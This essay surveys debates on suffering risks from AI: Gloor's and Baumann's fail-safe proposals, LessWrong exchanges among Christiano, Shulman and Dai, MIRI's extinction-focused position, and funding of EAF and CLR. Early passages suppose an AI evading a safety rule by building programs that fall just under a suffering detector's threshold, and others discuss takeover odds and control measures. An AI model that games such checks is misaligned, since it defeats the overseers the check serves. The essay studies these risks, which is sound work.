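Baumann hoped that if developers blocked a harmful plan, the AI's nearest substitute would at least involve less suffering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. An AI with a primary goal and an imperfect safety goal that conflicts with it will probably look for loopholes in the safety goal.

Suppose an AI wants millions of worker programs and a rule forbids any program that a detector classifies as suffering. The permitted program closest to a forbidden one may fall slightly below the detector's threshold but, because the two are so similar, suffer just as much.

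The outcome looks better if painless workers are nearly as efficient. Gloor had argued that an AI with no preference against suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit. By the same reasoning, even a weak preference against suffering would stop it when the benefit is slight. He guessed that an AI devoted to creating happy simulations, but willing to cooperate with people who want to reduce suffering, might avoid most of the suffering caused along the way by giving up no more than 15 per cent of the happiness. Such an AI would actually be trying to avoid suffering, so it would have no reason to exploit the detector's mistakes. But this depends on giving the AI reliable values, which is the problem that fail-safe measures were supposed to get around.

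### The trouble with a modest goal

Gloor wanted the backup to be "simpler" and "less ambitious" than the main goal. But he also inferred that a paperclip protector, whose goal is modest, might cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. A carelessly chosen backup could turn a near miss into an AI like the protector.

To avoid this, the backup has to limit the AI's actions as well as its goals. An AI told to keep one paperclip safe can always make it a little safer, but it has less room to do damage if it only has to keep the paperclip safe for an hour and can use no more than a fixed amount of energy. Arbital's Task AGI has limits of this kind, but making a powerful AI respect them is a large part of the alignment problem.

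Sotala and Gloor kept the backup in their 2017 article, with nearly the same wording, and mentioned another objective for a fail-safe AI: buying time for people to solve alignment more carefully. That is a modest aim for the final outcome, but it could be very demanding in practice, since buying time might mean stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

### Why a developer would adopt a dummy goal

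Dummy goals avoid some of these problems. Developers would use one from the start of testing, so no check has to be triggered and no AI has to accept a replacement goal.

The difficulty is finding researchers who would want a dummy goal. Gloor was thinking of researchers at an early stage who considered a sudden jump to superintelligence very unlikely. They would see a dummy goal as protection against something that almost certainly wouldn't happen, so they would adopt it only if it were almost no trouble. Researchers who took the danger seriously would accept more trouble, but they would also have better options, such as not running the test.

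The drawback is also likely to be large, because the safest tests would leave out many of the abilities that make a system worth building. Baumann proposed "benign test environments" with simple goals, but acknowledged that the environment also had to be complex enough to test an advanced system. He suggested arranging tests so that an unsafe AI wouldn't model other minds, since modelling them could lead to extortion or to simulations that suffer. But a developer who wants to know whether a system can negotiate, teach or write a persuasive letter has to let it model other people.

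A regulator or a shared industry standard could change this calculation, since a developer would lose less from a precaution that its competitors also had to adopt. Gloor's report didn't discuss that possibility. The 2017 article's recommendations didn't include dummy goals. They put general alignment work first and added Yudkowsky's proposal to keep designs far from any that would cause vast suffering.

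### Gloor's retraction

In a comment on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann's 2018 overview, Gloor wrote that most of the ideas in his own 2016 report now seemed to him "inapplicable and way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising alignment approaches. He added that he disliked many of Baumann's focus areas for similar reasons. The comment can be attributed to Gloor because it links to the 2016 report as the writer's own work, and he was its only author.

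He didn't say which ones. "Clumsy" seems a fair description of a hard-coded rule against creating suffering, and Baumann had himself called tripwires "rather flaky". The word fits other proposals less well. In one, which Baumann had adapted from Christiano's work, a capable AI searches for situations where a new AI might cause an s-risk, and the developers train the new AI on those situations. In another, one team of AIs argues for a plan before a human judge, a second argues that the plan is flawed, and a third argues that carrying it out would be an s-risk. Both were already close to mainstream alignment methods, so it is hard to see how they could be much clumsier than those methods.

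Gloor tentatively preferred research on bargaining, threats and the related decision theory, which became central to EAF's 2020 research agenda. He also liked surrogate goals, and ways to "safely do pivotal acts with AI without fully specifying human values just yet". A pivotal act is a single action that decisively changes the world, for instance by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. Using a limited AI for this and fully specifying human values later is very close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a Task AGI. Gloor knew Yudkowsky's argument for hyperexistential separation, since he linked to the entry on it in the same comment.

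The report's title also became more modest. Gloor originally called it "Suffering-focused AI safety: Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", but the Center on Long-Term Risk now lists it with the subtitle "In Favor of 'Fail-Safe' Measures". The 2017 article linked to a web address containing the old subtitle and the comment linked to one without it, so the change may have come between the two. The change is consistent with a loss of confidence, but the retitled report's conclusion still describes fail-safe measures as a large and promising area.

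The retraction is good evidence against the explanation that extinction-focused researchers ignored sound proposals because they didn't care enough about suffering, since the founding report's author no longer thought most of the proposals were sound. Someone at MIRI who read the report and moved on might also have thought most of them unsound, although nothing in the comment shows that anyone there did.

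It is weaker evidence that the proposals can't work. Gloor said "most", not all, didn't single out backup goals or dummy goals, and gave no technical argument. Part of his complaint was a comparison with a better approach, but a fail-safe is meant for cases where the better approach fails, so even a clumsy one may be worth having. He also didn't give up the aim. He thought a lot of work remained in sorting out which parts of alignment research bore on s-risks, and invited anyone who understood the field to get in touch. Others have since pursued a similar aim by quite different means. Stastny (2025), for example, did so in *Plan B* with language models that may remain misaligned but could at least have better properties.

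### Whether partial success is worse than failure

The reader who had compared alignment methods to Google's search algorithms also gave the example of a sorting algorithm, which a programmer can easily switch from numbers to words. Gloor replied that these were good points. He granted that if most of the expected harm came from misaligned AI, people who wanted to reduce s-risks should simply work on the top priorities in alignment.

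But he doubted that it did. He argued that the worst failures, which arguably account for most of the expected harm, would not arise if nobody had ever tried to align AI. His main worry was therefore that alignment would work well in some respects and still go wrong overall. He thought it very unlikely that all alignment research reduces s-risks.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a related argument about power. If a climber is going to fall, giving her chalk is irresponsible because it helps her get higher first. Likewise, if an AI's first safety failure does more harm the more powerful the AI has become, a measure that only postpones the failure makes things worse. The argument assumes that the failure will come eventually. It also no longer applies once the harm reaches a maximum, because a fall from twice a fatal height is no more fatal. For someone mainly concerned with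 extinction, the harm reaches its maximum when an AI can kill everyone, but for someone concerned with suffering, the maximum is much higher. Gloor's argument has a similar structure, though his worry was about how close an AI's values come to human ones.

Baumann disagreed, replying that a completely misaligned AI is dangerous too, since it might create suffering as a by-product or get into conflicts with aligned AIs. Some designs in between might be much worse than either extreme, but others might be more benign. He thought the key question was whether alignment work made the especially dangerous designs more likely, and he didn't find it obvious that it did. Even if it did, people were already working on alignment, so a little more work might make near misses more or less likely.

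A toy calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose alignment requires two separate breakthroughs, each with probability p of succeeding. If both fail, the result is an uncontrolled AI. If only one succeeds, it is a near miss. The probability of a near miss is 2p(1 − p), which is zero if nobody tries, rises to 50 per cent when p is one half, and falls back to zero as p approaches 1.

If an uncontrolled AI causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss 10 units and a success none, the expected suffering is (1 − p)² + 20p(1 − p). It starts at 1, rises to about 5.3 when p is 0.47, and drops below 1 only when p passes 0.95. On these numbers, someone might wish that alignment work had never started and still welcome any further progress if p is already 0.6. If an uncontrolled AI is just as bad as a near miss, alignment work reduces expected suffering from the start. Neither Gloor nor Baumann gave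 a figure for how much worse near misses would be, or for how far alignment research had already come.

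## Written debates among alignment researchers: how likely, how tractable, how urgent

A year before Gloor and Baumann discussed near misses, a larger group argued about whether s-risks should be a priority at all on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and where many alignment researchers write. Kaj Sotala started the discussion by linking to the text of Max Daniel's 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. The discussion ran to 106 comments and is the fullest recorded exchange between suffering-focused and extinction-focused researchers.

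A reader who posts as cousin_it framed the debate by arguing that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction and surely wasn't a million times less likely. They asked for good arguments against everyone working on s-risks from now on.

### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano agreed that anyone who put the ratio at a million to one should mostly work on s-risks, but he didn't accept that ratio. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective.

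Let L be how likely an s-risk is compared with extinction, E how effective an hour of s-risk work is compared with an hour of alignment work, and B how many times worse than extinction the s-risk would be. An hour of s-risk work is then worth L × E × B hours of alignment work. With Christiano's guesses, L × E is 1/1,000, so an hour of s-risk work is worth more than an hour of alignment work only if B is more than 1,000.

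| L (likelihood) | E (effectiveness) | B needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1/10 | 10,000 |
| 1/100 | 1/10 | 1,000 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 10 |

If an s-risk would be a million times worse than extinction, the ratio cousin_it gave, an hour of s-risk work is worth 1,000 hours of alignment work, even after both of Christiano's discounts. If it would be only 10 times worse, an hour of alignment work is worth 100 hours of s-risk work. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI might do and still choose different careers. Christiano gave no value for this ratio, but his priorities make sense if he put it well below 1,000.

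His low estimate of effectiveness came partly from which s-risks he took seriously. He thought that even a strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, should ignore everything except "optimized suffering", which an agent produces deliberately and as efficiently as it can. Apart from causes nobody had thought of yet, only conflict seemed to him likely to produce it. The best direct intervention he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion.

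But he considered this much less urgent than alignment, because if alignment succeeds, people will have time to work out how to respond to threats, with capable AI to help them. He made an exception for the case where alignment fails, since the world might then be stuck with whatever decision theory the AI happens to have, which is probably mistaken. Fail-safe measures are meant for that case, so the exception matters more to people who expect alignment to fail.

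Another commenter also doubted that conflict was likely, since a superintelligence would probably dominate the world before it had any rivals. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees but are still divided into many competing powers.

Christiano thought that research to understand s-risks better and look for new interventions was much more attractive than any direct measure then known, and probably worth some resources even for people with ordinary views about suffering and happiness. This may be because research could turn up a measure as effective as alignment work, which would lower the break-even ratio in the table from 1,000 to 100.

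He also had a strategic reason. If only suffering-focused people were willing to do this research, they would have an incentive to spread their moral views, which he thought would be bad for people with more conventional ones. He proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks, doing the easiest useful work, and the suffering-focused side would do less that made the world's destruction more likely. Sotala cheerfully accepted.

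### How much worse than extinction

Christiano's objection to the million figure was partly mathematical. Suppose someone is undecided between two views of the future. In the first, happiness is hard to produce, so a flourishing future is worth 1 point and a tormented one −2 million. In the second, happiness is as easy to produce as misery, so flourishing is worth 2 million and torment is still −2 million. Extinction loses the value of the flourishing future, and torment loses that value and adds the misery. Torment is therefore about 2 million times worse than extinction in the first view but only twice as bad in the second.

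Someone deciding what to work on should average the losses, not the ratios. The average loss is about 1 million points for extinction and about 3 million for torment, so torment is only three times as bad. The average of those two ratios, by contrast, is about a million.

Christiano thought there was a good chance, say more than 25 per cent, that good experiences can be produced with as few resources as bad ones. At 25 per cent, the same calculation makes torment 5 times worse than extinction. The chance would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for the ratio to reach 1,000, his break-even point.

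The result depends on what the person is unsure about. These pictures keep the badness of torment fixed and vary how good the future could be. If someone is instead sure that flourishing is worth 1 point and unsure whether torment is worth −1 or −2 million, torment is on average about a million times as bad as flourishing is good. Moral views have no common unit, so it isn't obvious which quantity to hold fixed. cousin_it replied that they did not feel very uncertain about the importance of large amounts of human suffering.

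They also thought that causing pain should take fewer resources than satisfying human values, because pain is an internal state and much of what people value lies outside their heads. Given one universe full of pleasure and another full of pain, cousin_it felt the pair was clearly bad overall.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, suspected that people who have this reaction aren't picturing pleasures and pains of similar intensity. People accept pain all the time for love, money or having children, and mice will cross an electrified floor for a tastier treat.

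Shulman agreed that with current technology it is easier to cause extreme pain than extreme pleasure, and gave an evolutionary explanation. An animal that found an easy way to give itself intense pleasure would stop eating and reproducing, so natural selection favoured limits on pleasure. Boredom limits play, food becomes less pleasant when an animal is full, and human populations exposed to alcohol evolve resistance to it. Animals don't try to maximise their own pain, so there was no similar selection for limits on pain. With fine control over a nervous system, or a digital version of one, Shulman expected that designers could make pleasures intense enough to balance the worst pains of the same length.

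cousin_it granted that someone could build such minds. They doubted that people, even after long reflection, would want to hand the universe over to them. Shulman answered with the example of someone born deaf who later gains hearing. Music is not worthless to that person just because they haven't heard any yet. Most people haven't experienced torture either, and they still count it as bad. This moved cousin_it only a little. Music is known to be mostly safe, they wrote, whereas a series of changes to one's own mind might end with a person who wants nothing but paperclips.

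If Shulman is right and the person is a classical utilitarian, torment is about twice as bad as extinction, and Christiano's discounts are enough to favour alignment. A suffering-focused reader can accept everything Shulman said about nervous systems and still reject the conclusion on moral grounds. Christiano questioned those grounds. Suffering-focused writers often dismiss people's wish to go on living despite the risk of extreme pain as a product of evolution, and he pointed out that the horror of suffering is one too.

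Although Gloor had more reason than most to welcome cousin_it's conversion, he didn't endorse the argument for everyone. He was confident that s-risks should come first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness, so he and his colleagues had deliberately written a balanced introductory article. He also thought that near misses, though extremely bad by present standards, would mostly involve accidental suffering, which is far milder than what an AI could produce deliberately. This lowers B for the outcomes that most fail-safe measures were meant to address.

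### Many causes of misery, many conditions for happiness

David Althaus, who had presented backup goals with Gloor the year before, gave a different argument for pessimism. He argued that a very good future has to meet many conditions at once, such as freedom from pain, boredom, loneliness and injustice, while any one of several causes could be enough to produce a terrible future, such as a sadistic programmer, a totalitarian government or a mistake in one of several parts of an AI's design. He added that even an untalented novelist can invent a convincing dystopia, but hardly anyone can describe a convincing utopia in detail.

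If a good future depends on ten independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is only about 35 per cent. But the other 65 per cent includes an empty universe as well as a miserable one. cousin_it had pictured the possible AIs as a wide plain of designs that simply kill everyone, with one tall peak where alignment succeeds and a deep pit of suffering around it. Althaus's argument shows that the peak is hard to reach, but to show that the pit is large compared with the plain, he needed his further claim that an AI with pointless goals is more likely to create suffering than happiness as a by-product.

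Another participant questioned whether happiness needs so many conditions. An animal's life goes well only if many things go right, because it has to avoid every kind of serious injury to survive. But an environment designed for pleasure would be free of pain by default.

cousin_it then wondered whether one good definition of suffering, given to an AI, might rule out the worst futures in a single step. Gloor said that some people at MIRI might be thinking along these lines in their work on a "nonperson predicate", a test for computations that certainly aren't people and that an AI can therefore run freely. He warned against avoiding such suffering at all costs, though. If some simulated suffering early on made an AI easier to align, it could be the lesser evil.

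Althaus also gave a rule for choosing between the two causes. Suppose someone thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. They should help prevent extinction if they expect the future to contain 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and work on s-risks if they expect only 10. Althaus noted that the rule leaves out tractability, neglectedness and cooperation with people who have other values. Those omissions matter a good deal, since Christiano's case rested largely on tractability.

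### Wei Dai's case for waiting

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and decision theory, thought it was too soon to say whether it is good for civilisation to survive. The answer depends on unsolved problems in ethics and decision theory, he thought, and anyone who answers now will probably get it wrong. He preferred to work towards a future in which people, or a well-designed AI, could take as long as they needed to decide. If that AI concluded that civilisation was making things worse, it could act on that.

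Christiano pressed him on whether this made sense for someone who cares only about suffering. On that view, an average new civilisation is something to prevent. Christiano doubted that humanity's hatred of suffering would make it an exception, because he thought that almost all s-risks exist because of civilisations that hate suffering. Nobody would threaten to create suffering if nobody minded it. He wrote that moral uncertainty could easily justify waiting, but that a firm commitment to suffering-focused ethics could not.

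Dai replied that it seemed just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall, so he would wait either way. He asked why he should expect to know better now than a wiser successor would later, or why it would be too late for the successor to act if it wasn't already too late for people today. Gloor suggested in reply that the successor might never get it right, because some ingredients of its design, such as its prior beliefs or decision theory, may be both crucial and hard to get exactly right.

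Dai's argument is strong against trying to fix humanity's values in advance but weaker against fail-safe measures, because a near miss would happen while people were still trying to build the AI that was supposed to do the thinking. Dai didn't oppose specialised work. He had always assumed that preventing astronomical suffering and preventing extinction required much the same research, but he accepted that the community might now be large enough to split off the parts specific to s-risks.

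### Whether the forum already knew

cousin_it's excitement puzzled a commenter called komponisto, who had thought s-risks were "conventional wisdom" on LessWrong all along. After all, the forum had once had a notorious scandal about one. This was almost certainly a reference to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 post about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, which Yudkowsky deleted.

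Sotala remembered things very differently. He understood the conventional wisdom to be that a failed AI would most likely kill everyone, and that the next most likely result was a future that violated human values but made people very happy. He recalled that the main reaction to the scandal was never to discuss it again, and he had not seen anyone conclude that outcomes of this kind deserved separate investigation.

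Dai found forum discussions from 2012 onwards, including one in which cousin_it had apparently noticed the same danger. Althaus pointed out that the article that introduced the term "s-risk" had been shared on LessWrong in October 2016, and asked whether it had failed to get the point across. cousin_it had seen similar articles before, but this was the first that shook them. Another reader thought the catchy name had helped, since older essays had obscured the idea with terms like "computronium".

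komponisto then argued that MIRI's research covered s-risks implicitly, because decision theory deals with very bad outcomes as well as very good ones. A commenter called AlexMennen objected that decision theory is indifferent to what the outcomes are. It gives the same advice whether the three options are wealth, the status quo and death, or the status quo, death and torture, provided the gaps between them have the same proportions. komponisto eventually conceded that one idea might not have been conventional wisdom, namely that preventing the worst outcomes could require strategies of its own. Sotala replied that he took this to be one of the main contributions of Daniel's talk.

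That concession narrows the charge of neglect. The forum's regulars had known for years that an AI could produce outcomes worse than death, but most had not treated this risk as a separate research problem.

The talk also met plain hostility, though over a different subject, factory farming. Daniel had described s-risks as about as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. Brian Tomasik explained that "severe" meant how bad the experience is for each individual, but one reader, who regarded factory farming as an efficient way to produce food, still found the comparison absurd. People who give no weight to animal suffering were unlikely to worry about worker programs that suffer inside a computer.

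### The question about AI hell

The argument resumed after the release of GPT-4, when someone posted the question *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* to LessWrong and the EA Forum. Contrary to Christiano, the poster argued that preventing s-risks is more tractable than alignment, just as it is much easier at a shooting range to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. In the poster's view, aligning an AI means opposing almost every other set of values it might have had, while preventing s-risks mostly means preventing destructive conflict between AIs, and any rational AI should readily adopt a method that does so.

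The poster put the probability of an s-risk between 0.1 and 10 per cent. They said they would accept one second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million, though their answer changed a lot with the details of the scenario. Ratios that large outweigh everything else in the calculation. If s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction and equally tractable, work on the two breaks even at a ratio of only 10.

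Some respondents rejected the ratio. One thought an s-risk only a bit worse than death, and perhaps twice as bad as human extinction. They would probably not give up three hours of life to avoid an hour of the worst pain they had known. At a ratio of 2, s-risk work has lower expected value than work on preventing extinction, even on the poster's assumptions about tractability, unless s-risks are at least half as likely as extinction or s-risk work is much more effective.

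More of the answers were about likelihood. One respondent on the EA Forum saw no realistic way for an AI to be motivated to produce suffering, and thought it was also unlikely to do so by accident. Another, on LessWrong, argued that describing a perfect world to an AI takes many thousands of bits, and that describing the worst possible world takes about as many because it is the same description with the sign reversed. Developers who couldn't specify either world would end up with an AI that has more or less random goals and kills everyone quickly. The respondent concluded that only a very narrow range of technical skill would produce a hell by mistake.

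The argument applies best to an AI that maximises suffering. A participant in the 2017 thread had already pointed out that astronomical suffering doesn't require a maximiser. Filling a large part of space with people in bad conditions and stopping them from leaving is enough. That takes far less information than a perfect hell, though still more than a universe of paperclips. The respondent also acknowledged assuming the hardest version of the alignment problem. Researchers who think a rough approximation of human values would be enough to prevent extinction ought to give near misses a higher probability, and the respondent couldn't explain why they weren't more worried.

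One person answered that they had a history of trauma related to pain, found prolonged thought about s-risks frightening, and suspected that a few alignment researchers avoided the subject for similar reasons. If so, forum threads would systematically leave out those researchers. They also leave out people who read the arguments and thought them too weak to answer. The suffering-focused side, by contrast, was well represented in 2017, when Sotala, Gloor, Althaus, Daniel and Tomasik all took part. The threads therefore show which arguments were in circulation and what Christiano, Shulman and Dai thought of them, but the number of participants on each side is not a reliable measure of the field's opinion.

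Agreement votes are a poor guide to how likely researchers think these outcomes are. In one LessWrong discussion, a reader was surprised to see agreement votes for the idea that a misaligned AI might keep present-day people alive to suffer, because they had thought the consensus was that this was very unlikely. *Varieties of Doom* objects that "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, lumps together outcomes milder than death and outcomes worse than death, which makes people appear to agree more than they do. If someone reports a p(doom) of 12 per cent, readers cannot tell how much of that is the probability of torment.

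The same essay blames LessWrong's most influential writing for an everything-or-nothing attitude to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar attitude as common among people who expect superintelligence, who often think that everything depends on whether alignment succeeds. If success and total failure are the only outcomes considered, there seems to be little use for fail-safe measures, which are meant to make failure less bad.

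### MIRI's staff and its current position

MIRI's Rob Bensinger addressed the moral side of the dispute in a 2019 comment thread. He found strict negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering ultimately matters, unappealing because he also cares about other things, such as friendship, adventure and falling in love. He would reject a theory on which only the taste of bananas matters for roughly the same reason.

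Bensinger asked defenders of the view to imagine a button that painlessly ends all life. If nobody presses it, billions of people will enjoy billions of years of happiness, and the only suffering left in the universe will be a mild itch on someone's shoulder that lasts a second or two. A strict negative utilitarian has to favour pressing the button. They might still decline, either to cooperate with people who hold other views or because they aren't certain of their own, but Bensinger doubted that these were the real reasons anyone would refuse.

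The AI version of this case explains why people at an organisation like MIRI would care about the theory. If someone is confident that a misaligned AI will kill everyone and contain no suffering parts, strict negative utilitarianism gives them no reason to prefer any alternative that contains even slight suffering. Bensinger exempted milder views that only give suffering extra weight, and he granted that in nearly all present-day decisions, helping people might amount to reducing their suffering. Bensinger's argument suggests that some of the resistance was to a moral theory that people associated with s-risks rather than to the risks themselves. It is not an argument against s-risk research, and Yudkowsky's principle of hyperexistential separation shows that MIRI's founder saw value in avoiding the worst outcomes.

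Bensinger was also the main writer of MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the dangers of AI that focuses on extinction throughout. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, reviewed it. MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. *The Problem* calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, starting with an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down advanced AI projects.

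Its technical argument implies that near misses are unlikely. The essay distinguishes between choosing the right goal for an AI and giving the AI any chosen goal. Near misses mostly belong to the first problem. According to MIRI, developers aren't on track for a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they are nowhere near being able to give an AI a goal they have chosen. It argues that training will instead produce goals nobody chose, and that an AI with such goals will use the Earth's resources for something else, without malice towards the people who die as a result.

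This is close to the argument from information in the thread about AI hell, and both leave out suffering that arises as a by-product, as in Gloor's third type of bad outcome. If MIRI is right that extinction has a probability of more than 90 per cent, a future in which humanity survives in torment must be at least nine times less likely. But that figure doesn't limit the probability of s-risks in which other minds suffer after humanity is gone.

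Several critics who commented on the essay thought it neglected the possibility of a few years with AI at about human level, which researchers could use to make later systems safer. One of them put the probability of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. They were disputing how likely people are to lose control of AI, and a lower estimate gives more weight to futures in which somebody keeps it.

Recent discussion of outcomes worse than death has concentrated on futures in which some people use AI to dominate others. When Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, published a comparison of the benefits of superintelligence with the risk that it kills everyone, a LessWrong reader complained that he had left out the possibility that powerful people align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Another reader answered that servitude makes no economic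 sense once machines do everything better, and that merely selfish rulers would probably allow others a comfortable life in return for some enforced gratitude. The first reader thought this overlooked the appeal of dominance, which has often led to cruelty without any economic motive.

A halt would not remove this danger. *Alignment to Evil* argues that even if governments stopped the race and used the time to solve alignment, authoritarians could capture the project that solved it, which could lead to dystopia. MIRI's essay argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it. If that is right, no dictator can use one yet. A successful halt would give researchers time to change that, and whoever then controlled the technology could use it to carry out their wishes.

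## Grants, staff numbers and surveys as tests of the charge of neglect

The charge that mainstream researchers neglected s-risks can mean that few people and little money went into the work, that the field's agendas gave it little attention, or that researchers considered the proposals and rejected them. The early version was about attention. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), discussions of the future tended to contrast extinction with utopia, and people rarely talked about futures full of suffering and often underestimated them.

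Accounts and staff lists show how many people worked on s-risks and what the work cost. Priority rankings, research agendas and surveys give some idea of how much attention s-risks received. Showing that somebody considered an idea and rejected it requires evidence of their reasons. People seldom write down why they didn't do something, though funders sometimes do.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF

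In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,000,000 over two years to EAF, the parent organisation of FRI, for general operations and some research. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the value of preventing suffering, but it thought that speculative, suffering-focused work needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". It had therefore felt ambivalent about EAF's work so far, though unambiguously positive about some projects. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

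The field's largest funder had looked at EAF closely enough to have mixed feelings, and the doubt it published was about how suffering-focused people communicated. Its explanation does not discuss how likely s-risks are or whether anyone can reduce them. Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant, also worked with EAF that year on guidelines for discussing the long-term future. Critics later questioned how the guidelines and the money were connected.

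Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community, not as work on AI risk, even though EAF's research that year was mainly about conflicts between advanced AI systems. Anyone who adds up Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants will therefore miss it.

MIRI is a useful comparison because the same funder supported it in the same year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the amount as $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, including a sum added that November. That is 2.7 times EAF's grant, but MIRI was also still drawing on a three-year grant of $3,750,000 from October 2017. Spread evenly, the two grants gave MIRI about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped, five times EAF's $500,000. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750 for MIRI.

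The gap shows which organisation the funder wanted to be larger, but not that it left the smaller one short of money, since $500,000 was about half of what EAF planned to spend in 2020.

### The money EAF could not spend

In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation gave its 2020 budget as $994,000, enough for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff. It had $1,305,000 in reserve, about 15 months of expenses, and asked donors for only $185,000 more, with a stretch goal of $700,000.

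EAF also ran a separate fund that made grants to outside researchers. In 2019 the fund held its first application round and made six grants worth $221,306, which left about $600,000 unspent. EAF had planned to hire a research analyst to help with grantmaking but couldn't fill the position. It made two job offers that year, one for this role and one in operations. One candidate declined, and the other hire didn't work out within the first few months. EAF advised donors who liked the fund to support EAF itself instead, because the fund could absorb little more money.

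The research team was short of people too. It had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. It hoped that Jesse Clifton, a part-time recruit still finishing a doctorate in statistics, would take on the role in mid-2020. EAF was satisfied with its internal drafts but admitted that it had finished less written work than it intended. EAF was able to raise money in general. Its project soliciting donations from professional poker players had raised $5.2 million for other charities in 2018, about a third of it for organisations concerned with the long-term future.

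In 2019, the work was limited more by a shortage of people than of money, and another million dollars would probably have been added to the $600,000 already in the bank. But the reception may have contributed to the shortage of people. EAF thought its work had received less engagement than it could have because the suffering-focused and extinction-focused groups had hardly collaborated before 2018. After asking for feedback, it moved away from public moral advocacy and towards research.

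In May 2019, EAF invited mainstream researchers to a workshop near San Francisco called "Preventing disvalue from AI". Twenty-one came from leading institutes and laboratories, including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and judged the event about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. People who give up two and a half days for a workshop are already interested, so the ratings are a poor guide to their colleagues' views, but they do make it hard to argue that the big organisations refused to hear about s-risks.

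EAF's own priorities further complicate the charge of neglect. EAF considered near misses very important, but its new agenda, which was about conflict and cooperation among AI systems, didn't cover them. Most of Gloor's fail-safe measures had been meant for near misses and uncontrolled AI. By 2020 the main suffering-focused research group had also set near misses aside, so a donor who met EAF's full request would not necessarily have paid for any work on backup goals.

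### CLR's finances up to 2026

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all of the organisation's work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. Its budget has since grown, unevenly, to a few million pounds a year. Money was the tighter limit at the start of 2023, when the organisation reported a short-term funding shortfall, it cut that year's planned budget by 30 per cent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023).

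The figures below for 2022 to 2024 come from the Charity Commission's register. Those for 2025 come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget*, which leaves out depreciation and CLR's restricted fund for outside grants.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |
| 2025 (budget) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million |

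The shortfall didn't last. CLR finished 2023 with a surplus of about £1 million, partly because it had made cuts, and over the three years to 2024 it took in about £8.7 million and spent £6.1 million.

These totals are a poor measure of how much research was done. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) put staff costs at £857,000, down from £937,000 the year before. Rent and maintenance, depreciation, and a provision for repairs to an office that CLR had left came to almost £1 million, so the apparent peak in 2024 was largely due to the cost of moving. Cheaper premises also account for most of the drop in the 2025 budget, while the amount for employees rises slightly, to £880,000.

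CLR's income also doesn't show how much support came from the mainstream. In 2023 more than half of it, £1.63 million, came from "related parties", donors with a connection to the charity or the people who run it. In 2024 their share was about a fifth. The accounts don't include these donors' names, but CLR describes itself as affiliated with one of its funders, Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that it previously advised on grant-making. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both organisations. Some of the 2024 income came from within the group, as donations that EAF's Swiss charity passed on to CLR while closing down.

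Other donors also funded CLR. Its list of institutional funders, updated in October 2026, includes Open Philanthropy under its old and new names, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. The list has no amounts or dates, so it doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy gave after the 2019 grant. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records $200,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. That is less than a tenth of the donations and grants in CLR's budget for the year. CLR's list doesn't include the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, but CLR doesn't present the list as complete.

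The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) thanked the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute for two further grants, which paid for experiments on whether training an AI on games where one player's gain is another's loss makes it spiteful in other settings. A funder interested in cooperation between AI systems can support such a study without holding any view about astronomical suffering.

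### Money or people

In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) again spent less on staff than it could afford. The median forecast in *CLR Budget 2024* allowed about $1.6 million for employees, but CLR spent closer to $1.1 million at that year's exchange rate and ended the year with £2.5 million in the bank. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and one of the two people who took over left that August. For 2026 CLR sought $400,000, mainly to hire up to three more empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator.

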